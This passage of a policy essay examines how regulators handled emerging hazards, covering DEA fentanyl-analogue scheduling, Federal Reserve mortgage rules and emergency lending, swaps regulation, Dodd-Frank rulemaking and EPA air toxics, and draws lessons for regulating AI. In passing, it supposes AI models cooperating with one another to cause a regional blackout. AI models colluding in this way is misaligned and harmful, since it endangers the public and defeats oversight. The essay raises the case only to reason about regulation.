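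The statute bars direct court review of a temporary order. The justices accepted this because it only postponed a challenge, by up to 18 months at that time, and because a defendant could still contest the order at trial. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, wrote that the defendant's ability to do so was essential to the result.

These limits show how Congress can give an agency a broad emergency power that courts will uphold. They also slow the agency down. The DEA later needed months to document the abuse and risk that the limits require it to consider.

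### From single drugs to a class

In November 2017, the DEA told the health department that it planned to list fentanyl variants as a class. The department replied that it knew of no approved or investigational medicine among them and had no objection. The DEA published its notice on 29 December and its order 39 days later, on 6 February 2018. The interval was slightly shorter than for cyclopropyl fentanyl alone.

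The order describes five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule and puts any variant with at least one of them in Schedule I, unless another listing already covers it. The class contains thousands of substances, many of which may never have been made. The DEA publishes the names of variants as it finds them, but the ban applies to unnamed variants too. The DEA's *Chemical Names of Previously Controlled Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2019) names five that the order had covered since February 2018.

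This ban is broad without being vague. A chemist can check a molecule against the five changes before making it, and a prosecutor does not have to prove that the molecule acts like fentanyl. In the model from the first section, the class definition raises q, the chance that existing law covers the next hazard.

The order was legally bold because the DEA had to assess a current pattern of abuse for drugs that did not yet exist. It reasoned from the effects of related drugs and from traffickers' past behaviour. *Touby* concerned one drug that the DEA had named, so it did not settle whether the emergency power covers drugs that do not yet exist. The DEA based its class definition on a similar one that Britain had used since 1986. If the emergency power does cover such drugs, the DEA could have issued the order years earlier, and some of the delay after 2015 was due to the agency rather than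 to Congress.

The DEA could not make the ban permanent without a full evaluation by the health department, where officials doubted that they could complete one for thousands of substances. Congress had to extend the temporary order several times, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025) recounts. Congress made the ban permanent on 16 July 2025 through the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), known as the HALT Fentanyl Act, more than seven years after the start of a temporary order meant to last two.

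### Did the class-wide order reduce new variants?

GAO found that forensic laboratories reported fentanyl variants less often after the class-wide order, but most of the fall comes from a change in which variants were counted. Reports of variants that the DEA had not listed by name fell by 89%, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. The DEA had listed 11 variants by name shortly before the order, so the 2018 and 2019 count leaves out their 5,065 reports. Adding them back gives 5,852 reports, a fall of about 17%.

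The number of new variants is better evidence. The DEA identified 26 from January 2016 through January 2018, about one a month. From the order until the end of July 2020, it identified 12, about one every two and a half months. Laboratories also reported the later variants much less often. They reported acryl fentanyl, an earlier variant, 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times the total for all 12 later ones. If producers had been inventing variants mainly to keep their drugs off the list, they would have had less reason to once the law covered variants in advance.

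Other changes could explain some of the decline. China, a major source of the variants, banned them as a class from 1 May 2019. Border seizures of fentanyl and its variants from China had already fallen from 76 in December 2017 to three in May 2018. That fall began around the time of the DEA's notice, but American customs officers were also getting better at finding fentanyl in the mail, and Chinese companies may have expected their own government's ban. Meanwhile, criminal groups in Mexico were increasing their production of ordinary fentanyl. GAO did not determine what caused the decline. The order probably discouraged some new variants, but these figures cannot show how many.

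Prosecution records also do not show whether the class-wide ban deterred traffickers. By December 2020, federal prosecutors had used the ban in only eight cases. The low number could reflect successful deterrence, but traffickers could also have lost interest in variants for other reasons.

The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that favours limited government, argued that the order had reduced neither deaths from synthetic opioids nor trafficking in the variants. Human Rights Watch (2021) cites a provisional estimate of more than 93,000 fatal overdoses in 2020, a record. But selling fentanyl itself without authorisation was already a crime, so the order could do little about traffickers who switched back to it from the variants. Federal health statistics do not count deaths from the variants separately, but data from 28 states and the District of Columbia suggest that these deaths fell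 in 2018 while deaths from fentanyl rose.

### Harmless drugs and blocked research

A class defined by chemical structure can include inactive substances. In 1985 the DEA listed two fentanyl variants on an emergency basis because of their structure, and a year later it removed them because they showed no potential for abuse. The 2018 definition excludes both. Even so, civil rights groups told GAO that prosecutors had charged at least three people with Schedule I offences after 2018 over one of them, benzylfentanyl.

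The DEA replied that the two removals show that the system corrects its mistakes. By March 2021, the health department had also evaluated 15 members of the class and found that all belonged in Schedule I. But the DEA chose those 15 from drugs that had turned up in forensic laboratories, and dealers have little reason to sell inactive drugs, so the finding is weak evidence about the rest of the class. Of 31 variants that the DEA had listed by name and that would otherwise fit the definition, five had medical uses.

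Such errors may lead to long prison terms. Trafficking 100 grams of a mixture with any detectable amount of a fentanyl variant carries at least ten years in prison, while the threshold for fentanyl itself is 400 grams. Under the class-wide ban, a defendant can no longer avoid conviction by showing that the drug has no similar effect. Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021) warned of more pretrial detention and wider racial disparities in prison. Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice group, shared the concern about unjust prosecutions but thought that simply letting the ban lapse would lose any deterrent benefit.

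Critics say a class-wide ban hinders research, because scientists need special permission to study a Schedule I drug, and without studies nobody can discover that a drug is harmless or useful. Naloxone, for example, reverses overdoses even though its structure is similar to heroin's. The DEA responded that it had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the class, with a median wait of 56 days for complete applications. But those figures leave out scientists who never applied, just as the FDA's figures on COVID-19 tests left out laboratories that did not try. One researcher told GAO that his institution was too small to manage the process. Approvals from universities and states can also push the total wait past a year.

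The HALT Fentanyl Act partly addresses this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), scientists with certain federal funding or FDA permission can now use a simpler process, and the DEA must act on a new applicant within 45 days. But Congress did not include a fast way to take a harmless substance off the list. In 2019, a federal working group had recommended one that would have given the DEA 90 days to act once the health department found that a substance had no potential for abuse.

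### Nitazenes and orphines

The class-wide ban covers only fentanyl's relatives. Nitazenes are a different family of opioids, and as they spread, the DEA went back to naming drugs individually. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025) lists seven in a single emergency order. Then came a third family, the orphines. On 1 July 2026 the DEA gave notice that it would list four of them, according to Filter's *Of Course 7-OH and Cychlorphine Fit Schedule I Criteria* (2026), an article critical of emergency bans. Laboratories had detected one of the four, cychlorphine, about 230 times since it first appeared in 2022, but had detected two others only twice each, so the DEA is now willing to act on much less evidence of actual use.

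| Hazard | First clear warning | Legal power to act | First binding measure | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fentanyl variants | 2015 at the latest, when the DEA began its series of emergency orders | 1984 for emergency listing | Analogue Act, 1986; class-wide order, 6 February 2018 | *Touby* upheld the emergency power in 1991, for a single drug |
| Cychlorphine | 2022, when laboratories first identified it | 1984 for emergency listing | Analogue Act, if a jury finds it similar enough; DEA planned an emergency order for 31 July 2026 | None before the planned order |

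Producers may have moved to these families because of the class-wide ban, but the order of events alone does not prove it. Congress could try to cover all of them by defining the banned class by the drugs' effect. A 2019 bill would have banned every opioid that acts on the same receptor as morphine, whatever its structure. Such a law would reach drugs nobody has thought of yet, but someone would have to test a new drug to know whether the law covered it. The DEA avoided a test of effect in 2018 for this reason, while health officials thought one would keep harmless substances from being banned.

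An AI regulator would face this choice knowing less than a drug regulator does. Chemists can often predict how a small change to fentanyl will alter its effects, though they are sometimes wrong. Nobody can yet tell from a model's size or design whether it will cooperate with other models to cause a regional blackout. A legislature could instead ban AI systems based on their dangerous effects, but the regulator would then have to prove those effects, as prosecutors do under the Analogue Act.

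## Financial regulators before, during and after the 2008 crisis

Unlike the DEA, which kept using the powers Congress gave it, if slowly, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barely used one of its broad powers. In 1994 Congress told the Fed to prohibit unfair mortgage lending, and the Fed took nearly 14 years to issue a general rule. Yet in the 2008 financial crisis it used another broad power, to lend in emergencies, over a single weekend. Congress also passed specific laws on finance. In 2000 it excluded a large class of contracts from regulation, and in 2010 it ordered agencies to write close to 400 rules, many by fixed dates.

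### The mortgage power of 1994

In the early 1990s, some lenders made very expensive loans to homeowners with little income but substantial equity. Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024) describes elderly homeowners who borrowed to replace a roof without knowing that their payments could rise or that they could lose the house. Borrowers who fell behind often refinanced, and the fees on each new loan took more of their equity.

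Congress responded in September 1994 with the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act (HOEPA), which combined a specific rule with a broad mandate. The rule covered refinancing and home improvement loans with an interest rate more than 10 percentage points above that of comparable government bonds, or with fees above 8% of the loan. For those loans, Congress banned certain risky terms and the practice of lending without regard to the borrower's ability to repay.

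The Act's broad provision applied to all mortgages. The current text orders the regulator to prohibit practices that it "finds to be unfair, deceptive, or designed to evade" the Act. According to *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the Senate committee wanted this provision because it thought that listed prohibitions were "an imprecise tool of policy" and that "new products and practices may emerge". The usual argument for a broad mandate is the same, that legislators cannot foresee everything.

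The statute uses the word "shall", so the Fed had a duty to issue rules, but only once it found a practice unfair. Congress set no deadline for looking for such practices, so the Fed could go without issuing a rule for as long as it made no finding. In today's U.S. Code, this text appears under the heading "Discretionary regulatory authority".

### Why the general rule took until 2008

Consumer advocates described lending abuses to the Fed at hearings in 1997, according to *Subprime Lending*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. Fed staff who helped draft the report on those hearings avoided recommending any one approach, citing the board's "traditional reluctance to support substantive limitations on market behavior". In June 2000 the housing department and the Treasury reported "substantial evidence of too-frequent abuses" in subprime lending, meaning loans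 to people with weak credit histories. It would be hard to date the first clear warning much later than that.

The Fed's staff then proposed to stop all mortgage lenders from lending on the value of the house without regard to whether the borrower could repay. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Expansion* reports that Fed officials rejected this. In December 2001 they adjusted the specific part of the Act instead. They lowered the interest threshold from 10 points to 8, the lowest that Congress allowed, and counted the price of a much criticised type of insurance as a fee. Fed economists expected the share of subprime first mortgages that the Act covered to rise from 9% to as much as 38%. The Act ended up covering about 1% of subprime loans, probably in part because lenders changed their terms to stay below the thresholds, much as chemists altered fentanyl. The insurance change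 worked better. Lenders largely stopped selling the product, a result that Edward Gramlich, the Fed governor in charge of consumer matters, called "a very striking success".

By a strict count, the Fed took 18 months to respond, from the June 2000 report to its December 2001 rule. But that rule left almost all of the problem unaddressed. By 2006, subprime lenders were making $600 billion of loans a year, 23.5% of all new mortgages. The Fed issued a general rule in July 2008, 97 months after the report. It covered virtually all subprime loans and required lenders to verify borrowers' income and consider whether they could repay. By then the subprime market had been shut for a year, and the main requirements took effect only in October 2009.

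Notice and comment explain little of this delay, since the Fed published its proposal in December 2007 and finished the rule seven months later. Fed officials gave other reasons. Scott Alvarez, the Fed's general counsel, told the commission that a broad rule would also stop honest loans, because its drafters "just couldn't think of all of the details", and that lenders could easily get around a detailed rule. Evasion of the 2001 thresholds supports his second point. Commentators also struggled to define predatory lending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Predatory Lending Primer*. But the staff's proposal did not depend on such a definition or on a list of tricks, and in 2008 the Fed adopted much the same requirement for subprime loans.

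Another worry was that regulation would cut off credit to people who had long found it hard to borrow. That would have been a real harm, and even Gramlich wanted the subprime market to grow. Officials also doubted that anyone would enforce new rules. The Fed's rules bound every mortgage lender, but it had no power to supervise independent mortgage companies, and Gramlich compared the result to "a city with a murder law, but no cops on the beat". The Fed could have examined lenders that belonged to bank groups, but in January 1998 it formally decided not to do so routinely, and it began only with a pilot programme in July 2007. Alan Greenspan, chairman until 2006, told the commission that the Fed lacked the resources and that a partial inspection would give lenders an undeserved seal of approval. The commission replied that the Fed pays its expenses from interest on the bonds it holds, so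 Greenspan could have argued for more examiners without asking Congress for money.

Officials' beliefs about regulation probably mattered more than any of these difficulties. Alvarez recalled a "mind-set" in those years "that there should be no regulation" unless someone had already identified a problem. Patricia McCoy, a law professor who advised the Fed on consumer matters, said that officials dismissed complaints unless someone could prove a broad problem that threatened the whole system. Congress had not required such proof. Gramlich said he had privately urged Greenspan to act against predatory lenders but "did not really pursue it" because Greenspan was opposed.

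Some state legislatures acted faster. North Carolina passed a law in 1999 with a lower fee threshold than the federal law's, and other states copied it. But the federal regulator of savings institutions declared that state lending laws did not apply to the firms it supervised, and the regulator of national banks took a similar position in 2004. These decisions limited the states' rules while the Fed declined to write a general rule of its own.

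Nobody can show that an earlier rule would have prevented the crisis. Sheila Bair, who headed the federal deposit insurer, thought that checking income for every mortgage was the "one bullet" that might have prevented it. The commission called the Fed's inaction a "pivotal failure", but its members disagreed about the causes of the crisis. The Federal Depository Library Program's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) lists 126 pages of dissenting views. Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, had shared many of the doubts about HOEPA but later concluded that it was "probably the best method then available to address unsafe mortgage lending".

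### Emergency loans over a weekend

The Fed's other broad power dates from July 1932, when Congress added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act. Thousands of banks had failed since the start of the decade, and sound businesses could not borrow. The section let the Fed lend to companies other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". At least five board members had to agree, and the borrower had to offer collateral and show that it could not get adequate credit elsewhere. Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* recounts that the board authorised lending five days after the section became law, but the Fed made only 123 loans in four years, worth $1.5 million in total. It made no further loans to non-bank companies under the section until 2008.

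On Thursday 13 March 2008, the investment bank Bear Stearns was running out of cash. The Fed provided an emergency loan the next morning, and by Sunday it had agreed to finance the firm's sale to JPMorgan Chase. *The History of a Powerful Paragraph* (Fettig, 2008) gives the amount as $29 billion. On 16 September, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Fed offered up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities. *Emergency Tools* (Walker, 2016) explains that both rescues relied on section 13(3). Lending under the section peaked at $710 billion in November 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020). The borrowers repaid all of it with interest, and the Fed earned more than $30 billion.

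Courts ruled on the AIG rescue only years later. In 2015 a judge held that the Fed had no authority to demand almost 80% of AIG's shares as a condition of the loan, but awarded no damages to the shareholders who had sued. An appeals court dismissed the claim in 2017 because those shareholders had no right to bring it.

The rescues of single firms were unpopular. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis, which narrowed section 13(3). The Fed may now use the section to lend only through programmes open to many borrowers, and only with the Treasury secretary's approval. It may no longer lend "for the purpose of aiding a failing firm", as Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, explained (Federal Reserve, 2015). Congress kept the requirements for "unusual and exigent circumstances" and five votes.

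The Fed still acted quickly under these limits. When COVID-19 disrupted financial markets, it announced six lending programmes between 17 and 23 March 2020, four of them revived or adapted from 2008. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, and by Sunday the Fed had announced a programme that lent to banks against government-backed bonds at face value, which was more than their market value. Although one bank's failure had prompted the programme, any eligible bank could borrow, so it met the new requirement. Jeb Hensarling, a former chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, complained that Dodd-Frank "tried but failed to rein in the Fed's emergency lending authority".

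### Why the Fed was slow with one power and fast with the other

Ideology explains part of the difference. Greenspan's Fed was reluctant to restrict what lenders could sell, while Congress had created the Fed in 1913 partly to lend in a panic. The harm was also easier to see in a panic than in mortgage lending. Bear Stearns would have failed within a day, and the whole market would have seen it, whereas mortgage borrowers lost their homes one at a time while house prices rose and default rates stayed low.

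The procedures also differed, since a loan needs five votes and a contract, while a regulation needs notice and comment. Notice and comment can explain a delay of months but not of eight years, because the Fed finished the 2008 mortgage rule in seven months using the same procedure it could have used in 2000. By 2008, the harm was visible, many of the lenders who would have objected were bankrupt, and Bernanke had replaced Greenspan. Because these changes happened at about the same time, it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered most.

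The most important difference for an AI regulator may be whether the company opposes the action. A firm that needs a rescue asks for the loan, and people who dislike the rescue have little chance to stop it. Mortgage lenders had a strong reason to fight a ban on loans they were selling at a profit. An order to withdraw an AI model would resemble the ban, because the developer would object and perhaps sue. So the speed of the Federal Reserve's lending under section 13(3) is probably a poor guide to how fast an agency could use an emergency power against an unwilling company. The DEA's emergency orders, which took over a year to prepare, are a closer comparison.

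### Swaps and a ten-year exclusion

In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments that depend on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Banks negotiated most swaps privately instead of trading them on an exchange. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, largely left them unregulated. In early 1998 its chair, Brooksley Born, planned to ask the public whether that should change. According to *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, Lawrence Summers of the Treasury telephoned Born, reportedly to say that 13 bankers in his office were predicting "the worst financial crisis since World War II" if she went ahead.

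Born went ahead on 7 May with the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a concept release, which asks questions but does not yet propose a rule. The same day, the Treasury secretary, the Fed's chairman and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected publicly in *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998). They expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction over swaps.

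Opponents of CFTC regulation of swaps had a serious legal argument. Federal law generally prohibited trading futures outside an exchange. If swaps were a form of futures, courts might refuse to enforce existing contracts, so even a question from the CFTC could unsettle the market. The Treasury proposed a law to stop the CFTC from acting temporarily. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), Born warned senators that the proposal would prevent the CFTC from intervening even in an emergency. The Treasury told a House committee that it had "negotiated compromise language with industry participants who wanted somewhat broader legislation".

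In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with very large positions in swaps, almost collapsed, which seemed to support Born's side. But in October Congress barred the CFTC from issuing new rules on swaps until the end of March 1999, and leading members asked a working group of senior regulators for advice. The group recommended excluding most swaps from the futures law, and the chairman at a U.S. Senate hearing described its findings as unanimous. Born had left office by then, and her successor supported the recommendation. Congress enacted it in December 2000 in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which took most swaps between large investors and companies out of the CFTC's reach and barred the SEC from regulating them except to police fraud and similar abuses.

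The exclusion lasted until July 2010. While it was in force, AIG sold protection on mortgage securities without setting aside enough money to pay claims. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms and risks of a $79 billion exposure. A month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to determine the risks that Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts had created for other firms. This danger could grow without anyone breaking the law, and no federal agency could write general rules for the swaps market without a new statute.

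If the concept release counts as the first clear warning, Congress took 146 months to grant the power to regulate. The CFTC then took another 32 months to require dealers to put the most common swaps through a clearing house, which guarantees payment to both sides. Critics of specific statutes fear this kind of wait for a legislature. Even with a clear broad power, the CFTC might not have acted much sooner, because its leaders after Born agreed with the exclusion. But a broad power would have let a later chair change course, perhaps when the housing market turned in 2007, whereas under the 2000 Act that chair would have had to go to Congress first.

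### Dodd-Frank's close to 400 rules

In 2010 Congress no longer trusted regulators to act on their own. The Dodd-Frank Act required agencies to write close to 400 rules and set deadlines for 286 of those rules. According to a count by the law firm Davis Polk, reported in InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011), the agencies were expected to have completed 49 rules, about 12%, and missed 131 deadlines by the Act's first anniversary.

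Davis Polk counted a deadline as met once the agency had issued the final rule, even if it was late. ThinkAdvisor's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report on Law's Key Elements* (2012) reported that agencies had issued 51 final rules for the 200 deadlines that had passed by the end of 2011, so they had finished at most about a quarter on time. Later counts come from Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), Davis Polk (2014), Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016) and Davis Polk (2017). The 2015 count comes from theMReport's *Dodd-Frank* and PYMNTS. The totals fall slightly because Davis Polk revised its list.

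| Date | Passed deadlines with a final rule | All required rules that were final |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 85 of 221 (38.5%) | 123 of 398 (30.9%) |
| July 2014 | 153 of 280 (54.6%) | 208 of 398 (52.3%) |
| July to September 2015 | 192 of 271 (70.8%) | 249 of 390 (63.8%) |
| July 2016 | 210 of 271 (77.5%) | 274 of 390 (70.3%) |
| July 2017 | No separate count | 280 of 390 (71.8%) |

Agencies missed most of the deadlines, but the deadlines may have helped. By July 2016, agencies had finished 77.5% of the rules whose deadlines had passed. Subtracting those from the totals shows that they had finished 64 of the 119 other rules, or 54%. Congress may have set deadlines for the rules that were more urgent or easier to write, though, and general studies of deadlines are better evidence than this one statute. After 2016, progress almost stopped. Davis Polk described "an odd period of rulemaking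 stasis" in the first year of the Trump administration, with 80 rules that no agency had proposed.

Size alone does not explain which agencies were late. Dodd-Frank Update's *Dodd-Frank by the numbers* shows that after four years the CFTC had finished 50 of its 60 rules, while the SEC, a much larger agency, had finished 42 of 95. Yet in 2011 CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia had said that "we're not going to complete the work in the timetable Congress set", according to Parker Poe's *Dodd-Frank Act Progress Report Summer 2011* (2011). American Banker's *Almost Two Years, Many Rules Overdue* lists "intense lobbying efforts" among the reasons for delay.

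A rule on bankers' pay was still missing after five years. Congress had ordered six agencies to write a joint rule by April 2011 restricting bonuses that encourage excessive risk. They proposed one version that year and another in 2016, but finished neither. Some of them proposed the rule again in May 2024, 13 years after the deadline. Because all six had to agree, any of them could hold up the rest, and Congress had provided no fallback rule in case they failed.

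Even a finished rule could be overturned. The Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to make oil and mining companies disclose what they pay to governments. The SEC adopted a rule in 2012, and a court vacated it in 2013. It adopted another in 2016, and Congress cancelled that one in 2017. A third version followed in December 2020, more than nine years after the deadline. The specific instruction to write a rule remained in the statute throughout, but it did not stop a court or a later Congress from rejecting what the SEC wrote.

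### The power to designate dangerous firms

Dodd-Frank also gave regulators a very broad power. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, which can designate a nonbank financial company if the company's distress "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The Fed then supervises the company and applies stricter standards. Congress wanted this power to cover the next firm like AIG, whatever its business.

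The council took until April 2012 to publish guidance on how it would choose companies. It designated AIG and General Electric's finance arm in July 2013, then the insurers Prudential that September and MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued the next month, arguing among other things that the council had relied on "unsupported guesswork" and "vague standards", according to Courthouse News. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* summarises the business lobby's supporting argument that the council should first have assessed whether MetLife was likely to get into distress.

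On 30 March 2016, Judge Collyer cancelled the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Fin. Stability Oversight Council* (2016). Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC's "Too-Big-to-Fail" Designation* (2016) explains that MetLife was the kind of company the council could designate, but that Collyer found the process "fatally flawed". In its guidance, the council had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed distress and considered what would follow. It also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

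The council therefore lost because it had narrowed its own discretion in guidance and then departed from that guidance, not because the statute was broad. Without the guidance, companies would have had a stronger complaint that they could not know what the council wanted. An AI regulator that could designate dangerous developers would have the same problem, and it would find the question about vulnerability harder to answer. Insurers have failed before, so the council could have estimated the chance of failure. For a hazard that has never occurred, such as the hypothetical blackout in the first section, any estimate would rest on tests and simulations.

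The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018. The council had already released General Electric's finance arm in June 2016 and AIG in September 2017, and it released Prudential in October 2018, which left no designated non-bank companies of this kind. General Electric won its release by selling most of that arm, so the power changed at least one dangerous firm. For the others, the protection lasted only while the council's members wanted it and the courts allowed it.

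| Hazard | First clear warning | Legal power to act | First binding measure | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive mortgages | June 2000 at the latest | September 1994 | Narrow rule, December 2001; general rule, July 2008 | No ruling on either rule |
| Failure of Bear Stearns and AIG | March and September 2008 | July 1932 | None in the strict sense; loans within days | Claim over AIG's shares failed in 2017 |
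| Swaps | May 1998 | In dispute until 2000; none until July 2010 | Compulsory clearing, March 2013 | No ruling against the clearing requirement |
| Large insurers in distress | September 2008, when AIG nearly failed | July 2010 | AIG designation, July 2013 | MetLife designation cancelled in March 2016 |

### Industry pressure and capacity

Many critics attribute the inaction before 2008 to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying from 1999 to 2008 and "played a key role in weakening regulatory constraints". Banks could also choose among several regulators, so a strict regulator risked losing them to a more lenient one. Bair and Gramlich tried to persuade lenders to accept voluntary limits. Some lenders were willing, but the Wall Street firms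 that bought the loans refused, and the effort failed.

Regulatory capture describes the swaps dispute well, since the Treasury negotiated the text of its bill with the industry. It describes the Fed's mortgage decisions less well, because the Fed did not depend on lenders for its budget and Greenspan had believed in self-correcting markets for decades. The commission blamed a lack of political will as much as lobbying, and wrote that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". Regulators who sincerely share an industry's views can favor it without bribes or threats, with the same result for borrowers.

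Industry can influence specific laws too. In 1998 and 2000, financial firms got what they wanted from Congress, in laws that no later regulator could undo. Under a broad mandate, firms can press the agency year after year, while a specific exclusion preserves the influence they had when Congress voted. For AI, where a few developers know far more about the product than any official does, both dangers seem at least as large.

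Some regulators also lacked resources. The Federal Trade Commission had explicit authority to enforce mortgage law against non-bank lenders, but Henry Cisneros, a former housing secretary, told the inquiry that the agency did not have the staff "to go out and search out mortgage problems". Money alone might not have solved this, since the Fed had money and still did not look for such problems. A state that puts an AI office inside its financial regulator, as New York has, gains experienced examiners, but it will still need to instruct them to carry out examinations.

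### Did the rescue power encourage risk?

Some economists dispute that the emergency power, which looks like the one success among these episodes, really was one. They worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. If a bank's creditors expect the Fed to rescue it, they lend to it at low interest rates and stop watching what it does with the money. The bank then grows larger and riskier, which makes the next emergency more likely. On this view, response speed is a misleading measure of success, because a power that ends crises quickly may also cause more of them.

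William Poole, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, told Congress that the Fed had abused its emergency power in the crisis. Poole (2012) argued that the use of the government's credit "should be decided by Congress and not by an appointed body". The Fed's profit on the loans does not refute this objection, because a profitable rescue can still lead other firms to expect to be rescued.

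The evidence that creditors counted on section 13(3) in particular, the Fed's emergency lending power, is weak for the years before 2008, because the Fed had not used it to lend to a non-bank since the 1930s. The evidence is stronger for the six months after the rescue of Bear Stearns, when creditors had reason to think that Lehman would get the same help. The Fed let Lehman fail and then saved AIG, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that this inconsistency "increased uncertainty and panic in the market". Dodd-Frank's ban on loans to single failing firms addresses that problem directly. The House later twice passed bills to limit the power further. According to the Congressional Research Service, Fed Chair Janet Yellen objected that tighter limits would in effect take away the Fed's remaining emergency power.

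## Toxic air pollutants: a general power replaced by a list

In 1970 Congress let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decide which air pollutants were hazardous. By 1990 the EPA had listed eight and finished standards for seven, so Congress replaced the agency's discretion with detailed instructions, including a list of 189 substances in the statute itself. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a before-and-after test because the same agency worked on the same problem under both laws, but Congress changed much more than the list in 1990.

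### Why the EPA listed only eight pollutants

The 1970 version of Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covered pollutants that the EPA judged could cause deaths or serious irreversible illness. The agency chose which pollutants to list, with almost no guidance from Congress. Once it listed a pollutant, it had to issue emission standards by a short deadline, at a level that gave "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". The Act did not expressly allow it to consider cost.

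That was manageable for a poison with a known safe dose. But the EPA held that any exposure to a substance that causes cancer, however small, adds some risk. An ample margin of safety might then mean no emissions at all, and listing a substance might oblige the EPA to close an industry. The Senate's bill had explicitly banned emissions unless the EPA could show that an exception was harmless. The Senate committee expected the section to apply to "a limited number of pollutants" and named asbestos, cadmium, mercury and beryllium as candidates.

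Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985), argues that this design led reasonably well-intentioned officials to avoid listing pollutants because a listing had consequences they could not control. They put off decisions on chemicals that clearly caused cancer and worried too much about the scientific case for each one. The EPA's record mostly fits this argument. The agency proposed a standard for asbestos in December 1971 and issued it in 1973, but by 1990 it still hadn't listed cadmium. It listed benzene in 1977 and, according to Graham, was still adopting limits eight years later. Meanwhile, it was studying 37 "priority" pollutants, which were associated with an estimated several hundred to several thousand cancer cases a year.

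The statute was one of several causes. Many observers thought that toxic emissions mainly affected people closely exposed in the workplace, and litigation over many of the standards was almost constant.

The 1970 law therefore gave the EPA broad discretion over which pollutants to regulate but little over how to regulate them. Its failure is good evidence against that combination, but much weaker evidence against a mandate that also lets the agency decide how strict to be. Graham wanted Congress to move toward such a mandate by relaxing the deadlines and letting the EPA weigh costs against benefits. Congress instead chose the initial list of pollutants itself.

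### What Congress changed in 1990

The EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* put toxic emissions at more than 2.7 billion pounds a year and estimated that they might cause 1,000 to 3,000 cancer deaths annually. The new law told the EPA to set standards for each industry, covering the listed substances that industry emits. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) describes the standards for "major" sources, which emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed substance or 25 tons of several combined. Existing plants must do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12% of similar plants, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30. New plants must match the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA can set stricter standards after considering cost.

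Officials therefore had to measure what good plants were already doing, and no longer had to prove how much of a chemical was safe. Congress had seen a similar approach work for toxic water pollution in the 1980s, according to *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*. Within eight years of issuing a standard, the EPA must check the health risk that remains, using the old "ample margin of safety" test. In practice, the agency eliminates cancer risks above 1 in 10,000, leaves alone those below 1 in a million, and uses its discretion in between.

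Congress also set a timetable that required the EPA to issue standards for all the listed industries within ten years. If the EPA was 18 months late with an industry's standard, each major plant in that industry had to apply for a permit. The permitting authority, usually a state, then set the plant's limits at the level it thought the missing standard would have required. Companies therefore had much less to gain from delay, and those with plants in several states had a reason to want one federal standard on time. Congress provided no such fallback for the overdue Dodd-Frank rule on bankers' pay.

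Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), lawyers in Detroit, thought the new programme might prove no more effective than the old one. They were wrong at least about output, since the EPA has gone on to issue standards for more than 100 categories of source. (The Congressional Research Service gives that figure in one place and "over 230" in another.) The old programme covered seven pollutants in 20 years. Counting industries is different from counting pollutants, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

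Few studies have looked back at what the EPA's air toxics standards achieved, largely because data on individual plants are scarce. *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Air Toxics Program* examined five of the costliest rules from 1995 to 2000. It found important emissions reductions at printing plants and at pulp and paper mills, though the mills' reductions were smaller than the EPA had expected.

The EPA also missed deadlines. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) lists insufficient funding and court-imposed deadlines, which courts usually set after an agency has already missed one, among the agency's difficulties with section 112. Even so, EPA officials told GAO that the 1990 law gave them clear requirements and deadlines they had previously lacked. Under the 1970 law, deadlines started only when the agency chose to list a pollutant.

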